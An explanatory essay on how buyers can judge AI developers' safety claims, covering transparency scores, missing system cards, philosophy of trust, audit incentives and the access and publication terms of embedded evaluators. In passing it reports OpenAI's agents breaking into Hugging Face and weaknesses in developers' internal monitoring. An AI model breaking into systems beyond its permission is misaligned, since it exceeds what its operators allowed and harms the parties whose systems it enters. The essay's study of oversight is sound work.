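Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on how much they disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies for the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and scored 13 of them on 100 points of disclosure. The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

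The 2024 and 2025 averages are hard to compare because the researchers changed the criteria and made several of them stricter, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). But companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent a year earlier. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously given. AI21 Labs had one of the three highest scores in 2025, but it no longer disclosed the computing power and energy used for training, which it had disclosed in 2024.

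The best-known developers have not followed the pattern in Grossman and Milgrom's argument, where silence counts against a company, so those with the most to show publish and the others follow. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the range. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. The three most open companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may be more likely to ask questions and to think worse of a supplier that won't answer. However, the scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into its report, and they measure whether it discloses information, not whether the information is true.

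No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used, which makes the published scores harder to trust. A model that has already seen the questions can score well from memory, and a laboratory that reruns the same test will get the same score without detecting the overlap.

Several developers have released models before publishing a system card, or without one. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, which critics said broke commitments it had made to the American government and at an international summit. Google published one some weeks after the launch. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same month and said the model did not need a separate card because it was not a frontier model. In July, Nolan (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without a card, and that it claimed to have tested the model internally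 but gave no details. xAI published a card in August.

None of this shows that the models were unsafe. A company rushing to release a product may not have finished the paperwork. But customers who bought in the first few weeks had to decide without it.

Dye's problem arises when outsiders cannot tell whether a test took place. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, called Thinking and Pro, with a system card that covered only Thinking. In a forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author complained that they could find no safety results for Pro, which was probably the more capable version. They later added a correction saying that Pro is probably the same model given more computing power to produce several answers and choose between them, so the tests of Thinking may cover much of the risk. But they argued that the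 combination can do more than the model alone, and noted that OpenAI had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 separately on biology. OpenAI may have tested GPT-5.4 Pro without saying so, or may not have tested it, and outsiders had no way to find out. The gap had existed since at least an earlier model, o3-pro, and Mahajan and his co-author were embarrassed at how long they had taken to notice it.

Omissions are easier to notice when a developer has said what it will publish. In May 2026, OpenAI issued a framework required by California's AI safety law. In it, OpenAI said it would place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of human control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any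 tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under a separate framework of its own and published an unfavourable result, placing Astra in the highest category for cyberattacks. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control.

The allegation is not a legal finding, and the missing tiers do not show that the results were bad, since OpenAI may have thought its other assessments were enough. The hospital should still be more suspicious when the developer leaves out a result it promised than when it leaves out one it never mentioned. The watchdog could identify the omission only because OpenAI had listed the four dangers in advance.

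A detailed system card can also have gaps. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. The analysis also criticised the company for adding a safeguard that weakens the model on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users, and for overstating how far outsiders could verify the card. The analysis found similar steps backwards in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A hospital that read only the newest card would probably not notice that a detail had disappeared. It could compare the card with the previous one, or send every developer the same list of questions and ask about any left unanswered.

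## Whether checking creates trust or replaces it

A hospital that compares each system card with the last one and sends the developer a list of questions is behaving like a customer that doesn't trust its supplier. Some philosophers would add that even if every answer turns out to be true, the hospital has only found a way to manage without trusting the developer.

Their objection has two premises. The first is that to trust someone is to depend on them without guarding against being let down. Faulkner (2017) takes this view in *The Problem of Trust*, and gives the examples of leaving a closed diary where a partner will see it and of not asking for a second quote when a mechanic says a car needs a lot of work. The second premise is that checking is a guard, like locking the diary in a desk. It follows that the hospital may rely on a developer whose claims somebody checks, but does not trust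 that developer.

### Good will or incentives

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives the best-known account of the difference between trust and reliance. To trust people is to depend on their good will, while we can rely on their habits or fears without supposing that they wish us well. Kant's neighbours used his daily walk as a clock, and if he had overslept they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. Shoppers who have heard of poisoned food may still rely on fear of the new security guards to deter the poisoner. On this account, a developer that tells the truth only because a laboratory might rerun its test is like the deterred poisoner, and a hospital can rely on the developer's claims but does not trust the developer.

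Baier allows, however, that some precautions are compatible with trust. She describes a husband who leaves the children in his wife's care but suspects that some of her aims conflict with his. He can watch her more closely and still trust her, provided that she has some good will towards him. His trust becomes mere reliance only when he concludes that she does her duties solely out of fear of sanctions. So even on Baier's account, the objection holds only where checking is the listener's whole reason for belief. A hospital still trusts the developer if it thinks that the developer mostly wants patients to do well and that the prospect of a check helps keep the developer from putting a sales target first.

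The objection fails if trust is a judgement about the other side's incentives. Russell Hardin defends this view in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). In a passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he says that we trust people because we think they value their relationship with us and so have their own reasons to take our interests into account. A developer that hopes to renew its contract with the hospital has such a reason. That reason is stronger if the hospital would find out about a lie, so checking gives the hospital grounds for trust.

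A developer that has one sale to make and fears only a regulator's fine fits Hardin's definition less well, because it does not value the relationship. Faulkner objects that Hardin's account cannot explain trust between people who will deal with each other only once. Laurence Becker goes further, complaining that trust of this sort is ultimately just knowledge of other people or power over them. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who reports this complaint in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, replies that it oversimplifies.

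The hospital gains 1 from a safe model whether it trusts the developer or only relies on it, so the distinction matters little for the purchase itself. It matters more for whatever nobody checks. Baier points out that trusted people have discretion, and that the husband who relied only on fear would, if sensible, leave his wife almost none. A developer has a great deal of discretion, for example over which complaints from nurses to investigate and when to update the model. A hospital that relies only on checks should leave the developer as little discretion as possible, perhaps by buying one fixed version for a short list of uses.

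Baier also proposes a moral test for trust, which is whether it would survive if each side knew what the other relies on. Trust based on openly announced checks usually passes, because a developer has more reason to be careful once it learns that the hospital relies on them. But suppose that the gain from a lie equals the penalty, and that the developer believes checks expose half of all lies when they expose only one in ten. The hospital is then relying on the developer's mistake, and once the developer discovers the true rate, it can expect to gain by lying.

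### Accountability that gets in the way

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argues that people should try to place trust well, by trusting the trustworthy and refusing the rest, rather than pursue the usual aim of increasing trust. She says they don't need trust where they have guarantees or proofs. A hospital seldom has proof, because an auditor's report is itself a claim that the hospital has to take on trust.

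O'Neill also argues that accountability systems can damage the work they monitor. BBC Radio 4's *Taking Issue* (2002) quotes her complaint that public servants must account "in excessive and sometimes irrelevant detail to regulators and inspectors". One of her examples is a hospital that concentrates on its waiting list, even where the list's length is a poor measure of the quality of care. Similarly, staff at an AI developer who must document 200 required tests might have less time to investigate an odd result that they aren't required to report.

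A former inspector who introduced the BBC discussion disagreed with O'Neill and praised the culture of accountability. O'Neill does not want to abolish that culture. She wants less reliance on targets, and she wants professionals to explain their work to people with enough time and experience to judge it. Falling Walls' *How Intelligent Accountability Can Stop Bureaucratic Excess and Improve Governance* presents a later version of her case. In the lectures, O'Neill argues mostly from examples, so she makes the damage plausible but does not measure how often it outweighs the benefit.

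The accounting scholar Michael Power made a related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997), about the rapid spread of audits in Britain. He argued that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and that organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. Audits can then become rituals that comfort the public but give it little information, and a scandal after a clean audit tends to lead to calls for more audits. An auditor of this kind might confirm that the right manager signed every release form without learning whether the model misses urgent patients. McIntyre's *Audit, Education, and Goodhart's Law* accepts that some auditing is useful and necessary, but introduces a 1999 BBC discussion that reflects the same worry.

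Whether an audit is a ritual depends on how often false claims pass it. Suppose 95 per cent of developers with safe models pass, and so do 90 per cent of those with unsafe models. A hospital that initially thought a model was as likely to be safe as unsafe should be only 51 per cent confident that it is safe after a pass. If the hospital needs to be 75 per cent confident, unsafe models must pass at most a third as often as safe ones.

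An audit may deter misconduct even if its findings reveal little. Olken's auditors in Indonesia found mostly procedural faults, yet less money went missing where officials expected an audit. Power's argument therefore counts more strongly against treating a clean report as evidence than against holding audits.

### What a sample says about the rest

Confirming one randomly chosen claim gives a hospital some reason to believe a developer's other claims, and confirming more gives it more reason. If one claim in 20 were false, the chance that an auditor would check 59 at random and find them all true would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5 per cent. After such a result, the hospital can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one in 20 of the developer's claims is false, including those the auditor didn't check. If the auditor checks only 29 and finds them all true, the hospital can be about equally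 confident that fewer than one in ten is false. The checks thus give the hospital reason to rely on unchecked claims, even though it has no protection if they are false.

A clean audit supports only claims that the auditor might have picked and could have tested. It is weaker evidence of the developer's character. Suppose half of all developers are scrupulous and the other half will lie whenever it pays. If the audit was a surprise, a clean sample makes it more likely that the developer is scrupulous, because some of the others would have lied. If everyone expected the audit and the penalty was large enough, both kinds would have told the truth, so a clean sample leaves the odds even. Effective deterrence therefore makes checkable claims believable, but it keeps the audit from showing whether the developer would be honest if nobody could check.

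People seem to reason this way about each other. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan's *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002) reports two experiments. When partners had cooperated under a binding contract, participants attributed the cooperation to the contract, which limited how much trust could develop. They were more likely to credit the partner when the contract was non-binding.

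### When control backfires

Checking might also make people less trustworthy. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested a similar possibility in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give some to another, the principal, who had none. The principal received two points for each point the agent gave. Before the agent decided, the principal could let him give any amount or force him to give at least a set minimum. A purely selfish agent would give nothing if left free, so imposing the minimum should help the principal.

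| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given by free agents | Average given by controlled agents | Principals who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 26% |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 29% |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 48% |

When principals set a minimum of 5, the average gift fell by half. A minimum of 20 made no significant difference to the average, because the higher minimum made up for what agents held back. Many agents took being controlled as a sign of distrust. Agents gave more when the experimenters imposed a minimum of 10 on everyone than when a principal chose the same minimum.

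Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) explain that Falk and Kosfeld's finding attracted attention because economists generally assume that people respond positively to incentives. They compared older and younger people from East and West Germany to see whether the political system people had lived under affects their aversion to control. The effect may be smaller than Falk and Kosfeld's figures suggest. In *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 students. Some agents again gave less when controlled, but the reduction was usually too small to cancel the benefit of control.

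Unlike a check, a minimum also takes a choice away from the agent. An honest speaker who is checked can still say what he would have said anyway. Falk and Kosfeld's result applies to checking only if people find being checked insulting too.

Even if checking leads some honest people to lie, that harm has to be large before it outweighs the lies that checking stops. Goodin, in *Trusting individuals versus trusting institutions*, uses a simple model to ask how far enforcing contracts would have to erode private virtue before people would do better to trust each other. For the hospital, suppose that of 100 developers with failed models, 80 would admit the failure unprompted and 20 would lie, and that checking stops half of all lies. If no one else starts lying, ten lies get through instead of 20. Checking does net harm only if it leads more than 20 of the 80 honest developers to lie. If only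 five of the 100 would have lied without checks, it does net harm once more than five others start lying. If 20 would have lied but checking stops nine lies in ten, fewer lies would get through than before even if all 80 honest developers started lying. Checking is therefore most likely to do net harm when it is weak and most people are already honest.

### Whether companies take offence

Checking a company's claims can insult its employees. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), by Daniel Nagin and colleagues, examined how employees responded to monitoring at a business that ran telephone call centres. The company varied how closely it monitored employees' reports of their calls. When monitoring fell, many employees cheated more, as a calculating employee would, but many others did not change their behaviour. Whether employees cheated more was related to how well they thought their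 employer treated them.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied organisations in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), using a decade of records from American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act. Plants that had promised to police themselves were more likely to keep the promise when regulators inspected them heavily. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Inspection seems to have supported voluntary effort, while threats may have undermined it, although Short and Toffel did not assign either at random. The tax studies in Chile and Uruguay also found that firms paid more when warned of audits.

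On this evidence, the risk that checks discourage voluntary effort is a weak reason to exempt AI companies from them, though it may be a better reason to take care over how auditors treat staff. A safety researcher who follows up a strange result on her own initiative is doing something no rule can require, much as the uncontrolled agents did in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment. She may find an audit less insulting if the law requires one of every developer, because it would then not signal distrust of her employer in particular.

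### Labels on AI systems

Most buyers will never read an AI system's audit report, but they may see a label showing that the system passed the audit. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About four in five said they expected to be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such as human oversight or independent assurance.

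Experiments with actual labels give mixed results. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), and found that a label increased stated trust in AI and willingness to use it, whether the stakes were low or high. Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues (*In Seal We Trust?*, 2024) found no general effect. A seal raised trust only among people who trusted the institution that issued it. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

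Calling AI "trustworthy" can affect how people see it even without an audit. For *The Impact of Labeling Automotive AI* (2025), John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change how people judged particular situations on the road, but it led them to see the technology as more benevolent. A label can therefore suggest the good will that Baier had in mind, which an audit of a car's software cannot find.

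None of these experiments compared a thorough audit with a superficial one, so they cannot show whether better audits increase trust more. Evidence from websites suggests that they may not. Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) that sites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal was easy to get, and untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from it. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission said that TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the yearly rechecks it had promised. The sites kept their seals, and visitors could not tell that rechecks had been missed.

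Buyers can respond to quality when a label shows it. In 1998, Los Angeles County began to make restaurants display the grade from their last hygiene inspection. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that customers then favoured restaurants with better grades, inspection scores rose, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell. But Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness. Diners had used the grades as intended, but the grades may have been a poor guide to whether the food would make them ill.

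## What makes the checker believable

A diner who relies on a restaurant's hygiene grade is trusting an inspector she has never met. Similarly, when the hospital relies on an auditor's report that a developer's safety claims are true, it is trusting checks it didn't watch. The report is a claim by a second speaker, who may be honest, mistaken, lazy or hoping for the developer's next contract. It is also cheap talk if nobody can check the auditor and the auditor loses nothing by being wrong.

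The auditor's word therefore needs the same kinds of support as the developer's. Someone might repeat a sample of the auditor's work, a regulator might take away its licence for a false report, or the auditor might have turned down money that a less scrupulous one would accept. Adding an auditor helps only if the hospital can judge this support more easily for the auditor than for the developer. It often can, because one auditor may report on many developers, and an auditor doesn't automatically profit when the hospital buys.

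### The parts of v

Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) defined the quality of a financial audit as the probability, in the market's estimation, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounts and report it. She could take the audit itself for granted, because the law requires listed companies to have one. Few AI claims get a compulsory audit, so v, the chance of being checked, also has to include the chance that anyone looks at the claim:

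v = chance of examination × chance of discovery × chance of publication.

Each chance is conditional on the previous step having succeeded. Suppose an auditor examines every safety claim a developer makes, finds half of the false ones and publishes 60 per cent of those findings. Then v is 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The developer can truthfully advertise that an outside auditor examined all its claims, even though the public would not learn about 70 per cent of the false ones.

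When the gain from a lie and the penalty are both 10, and the check comes before the hospital buys, honesty requires a v of 0.5. The auditor could reach that by publishing everything it discovers, or by raising its rate of discovery from 50 to 83 per cent. Discovering more takes more experts and time, while publishing more may only require changing a clause in the contract. If neither improves, the penalty has to rise from 10 to about 23.

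DeAngelo linked discovery to an auditor's technical ability and publication to its independence from the client. A developer can make discovery more likely and publication less likely by offering the auditor much deeper access in return for the right to approve the report. If discovery rises from 50 to 90 per cent and publication falls from 60 to 30 per cent, v falls from 0.30 to 0.27. The developer may still fix some of the faults the auditor finds, but the hospital can't tell whether it has.

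### False alarms

An auditor can also report that a true claim is false. Suppose this happens to 5 per cent of true claims, and the auditor catches 30 per cent of lies (v = 0.3). If 60 of 100 developers have safe models and the other 40 all lie, the auditor accuses 12 liars and three honest developers, so one accusation in five is mistaken.

Heavy penalties make false accusations more expensive for honest developers. A developer with a safe model earns G if the hospital buys and loses F if the auditor wrongly accuses it. Speaking up is worth the risk only if the chance of a false alarm is no higher than G / (G + F). To deter a liar, v must be at least that same level. The penalty must therefore be large enough to deter liars but not so large that it deters honest developers from speaking up. With G at 10, v at 0.3 and false alarms at 5 per cent, any penalty between about 23 and 190 works.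 If false alarms rise to 20 per cent, the upper limit falls to 40. If the auditor accuses honest and dishonest developers equally often, no penalty can deter liars without also deterring honest developers.

Letting the developer comment on a draft is the obvious protection against factual errors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct such errors while preventing undue influence over the conclusions. These aims are hard to separate in practice, since a developer that disputes a number can use the same meeting to object to the tone.

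### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how an auditor's incentives affect its reports comes from an experiment with factories in western India. Since 1996, the High Court of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant in the experiment normally chose and paid its own private auditor. The rules looked strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed an inaccurate report could lose its certificate.

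Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but measuring pollution properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and gave them little more than a formal review.

For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these arrangements for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They assigned each of those plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, with higher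 fees for those whose readings matched the re-checks more closely.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also re-checked some plants audited under the old system, without warning those plants' auditors. This gave Duflo and colleagues two measurements of the same pollutants for both groups. The percentages in the table are based on their estimates.

| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Random auditor, pooled pay, re-checks |
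|---|---|---|
| Average fee in rupees | 24,000 | 45,000 |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |

Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings were false reports of compliance. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. If auditors seldom reported a reading within the limit as over it, they hid about two thirds of the readings over the limit under the old system and about one in seven under the new one. Roughly 30 per cent of plants submitted no audit in a given year, some because they had closed or disputed that the rules covered them. If those plants broke the limits as often as the rest, v rose from about 0.25 to about 0.6.

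Under the old system, auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where a report is unlikely to attract attention. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors placed 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with only 19 per cent in the re-checks. Under the new system, auditors still placed 39 per cent of plants in that band, compared with 14 per cent in the re-checks, so some were probably still inventing figures.

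Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. To judge whether an auditor was trustworthy, a plant manager would have needed to know who was paying for that particular audit.

The plants with the new system also cut their pollution in response. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had cut most. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. It did impose them, and nearly one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity supply at least once in the year before the experiment. If the regulator had never acted on the reports, making them accurate might have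 reduced pollution much less.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all four together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would have been weak alone. An auditor who is paid more but not re-checked can still take bribes. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor who is re-checked still benefits from a reputation for leniency. An auditor assigned at random will do less thorough work if the fee doesn't cover the full job. A developer that adopts one of these reforms and advertises its auditor as independent may therefore get much less than a quarter of the benefit.

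### When the client pays

Credit rating agencies had a similar problem. A company that issues a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that judges how likely it is to repay. In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of securities backed by American mortgages, and according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, 83 per cent of them were later downgraded. The downgrades alone don't prove bias, because many people with no conflict of interest also failed to foresee the fall in house prices.

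Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to isolating the effect of payment. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within one rating agency, the surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

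DeAngelo argued that an auditor with many clients is safer, because it has more to lose if it hides one client's problems. Suppose each of an auditor's n clients is worth 1 to it. If it publishes a damaging finding, it loses that client and keeps n − 1. If it hides the finding and an inspector discovers this, it loses its licence and every client. With w as the chance that the inspector finds out, hiding leaves the auditor (1 − w)n on average, so publishing is at least as profitable when

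w ≥ 1/n.

A 5 per cent chance of discovery is enough to keep an auditor with 20 clients honest, while an auditor with two clients needs a 50 per cent chance. Arthur Andersen, however, had thousands of clients and still approved Enron's misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. The formula treats the firm as one person, but the partners who looked after Enron had far more at stake in that account than the firm as a whole did.

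AI evaluators have a small n almost by definition, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI developer with access to non-public information. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise depended on a law, so each company could choose its own evaluators.

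Six days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead its first such partnership. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic said it would pay for Accenture's contribution directly because the work was urgent, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

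The company being examined chooses and pays the examiner here, as in the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest. DeAngelo's argument offers some reassurance, since Accenture has many other clients who might leave if it covered up a danger. But the evaluators themselves may depend mainly on one client, as at Andersen.

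METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, says it is funded mainly by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It took no payment from OpenAI for helping to investigate how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Turning down fees is a costly signal, though the lost income matters less to METR now that donations have grown.

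METR still needs the companies for access to unreleased models, and it accepts large amounts of free computing power from them. It has disclosed that both give it a reason to keep relations cordial. Even so, it reported several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March and in OpenAI's in October, and OpenAI signed a further agreement with it in November. The hospital can't see what METR may have left out, but the two reports show that METR doesn't publish only what flatters the companies.

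### What evaluators can see

An independent evaluator's findings are limited by how much it can examine. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release. It got four and reduced the scope of its work. NPR reports that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators.

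Embedded evaluators get more time. Six METR staff have had desks and company computers at Anthropic since 15 October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares them to bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

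Evaluators who work alongside employees may also become reluctant to criticise them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks come to see them as friends. But he also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. More contact with staff may therefore help auditors find problems but make them less likely to publish what they find.

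Staff also have to feel free to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni says the company told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property.

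OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said an investigation found that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, but it didn't describe what they did. An outsider can't tell from this who is right, since a company has good reason both to dismiss people who leak secrets and to call an unwelcome conversation a leak. Either way, if the remaining employees believe that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, they will tell the evaluator less.

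### What evaluators can publish

In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish. Its two unnamed sources said that the companies feared for their trade secrets and were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October.

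Anthropic replied that Reuters had not accurately described all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions. A company could still have a good deal of control under these terms, because if it decides what counts as confidential, it can remove evidence without rejecting a report. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

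The terms became clearer over the next six weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's agreements, including three tiers of access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes these in detail. The table compares four arrangements as they stood in late November.

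| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what internal risk teams see, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can make narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
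| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and staff, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Tests of models' behaviour after training, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic said its other partnerships, including the one with Faculty, were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR's. It has thus given the most freedom to METR, which it doesn't pay.

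OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's pledge of employee-level access. METR's work covers one large training run, and a possible second study is still under negotiation. Goodfire, the remaining assessor, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

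Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complaining that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to meet more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut its ties with METR. It hasn't, but he and his two former colleagues say the new terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to.

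Evaluators had set out their minimum conditions in an open letter in September, which more than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR's agreement with Anthropic goes a long way towards meeting the first two conditions. Retaliation is harder to rule out by contract, because a developer can choose not to invite an evaluator back.

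Evaluators may give in to this threat even if nobody makes it. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on Hugging Face and said that their edits after OpenAI's feedback removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they said their decisions about drafting and redaction had been shaped by a worry that they would discourage developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. Few auditors admit this, and the admission helps readers judge how far to discount the report.

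### Remedies and their costs

Pooled funding would break the link between an evaluator's findings and its income. Developers could pay a fixed levy into a common fund, and a third party could hire the evaluators. The Gujarat fee was nearly twice the market price, not counting the re-checks, and the researchers had to raise the money themselves. A permanent fund would need a compulsory levy, or the developers with most to hide would stay out. Donations would avoid that problem, but a developer could reasonably worry that donors who give because they fear AI would prefer alarming results, and false alarms also do harm.

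Random assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator. It worked in Gujarat partly because dozens of certified firms could all measure the same pollutants. AI evaluators are fewer and more specialised, and METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. A lottery among all of them might send experts on biological weapons to study a model's internal workings. If each kind of test had two or three suitable groups, a lottery could still choose among those.

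The need for secrecy makes this remedy harder to apply. Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators had discussed barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Applied to a whole organisation, that rule would reduce n to 1, and the evaluator would lose its only client by publishing bad news. For its work at Anthropic, METR instead keeps the embedded team's material from its other staff, even researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

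A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between a developer and an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues recommend one in both directions, and the KPMG case shows why. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired staff from the American body that inspects auditors and obtained confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect. Some KPMG partners then altered their paperwork, and in 2019 the firm agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. In AI, however, the people best able to examine a developer's training methods have often just left a developer, and some would take another job rather than wait a year.

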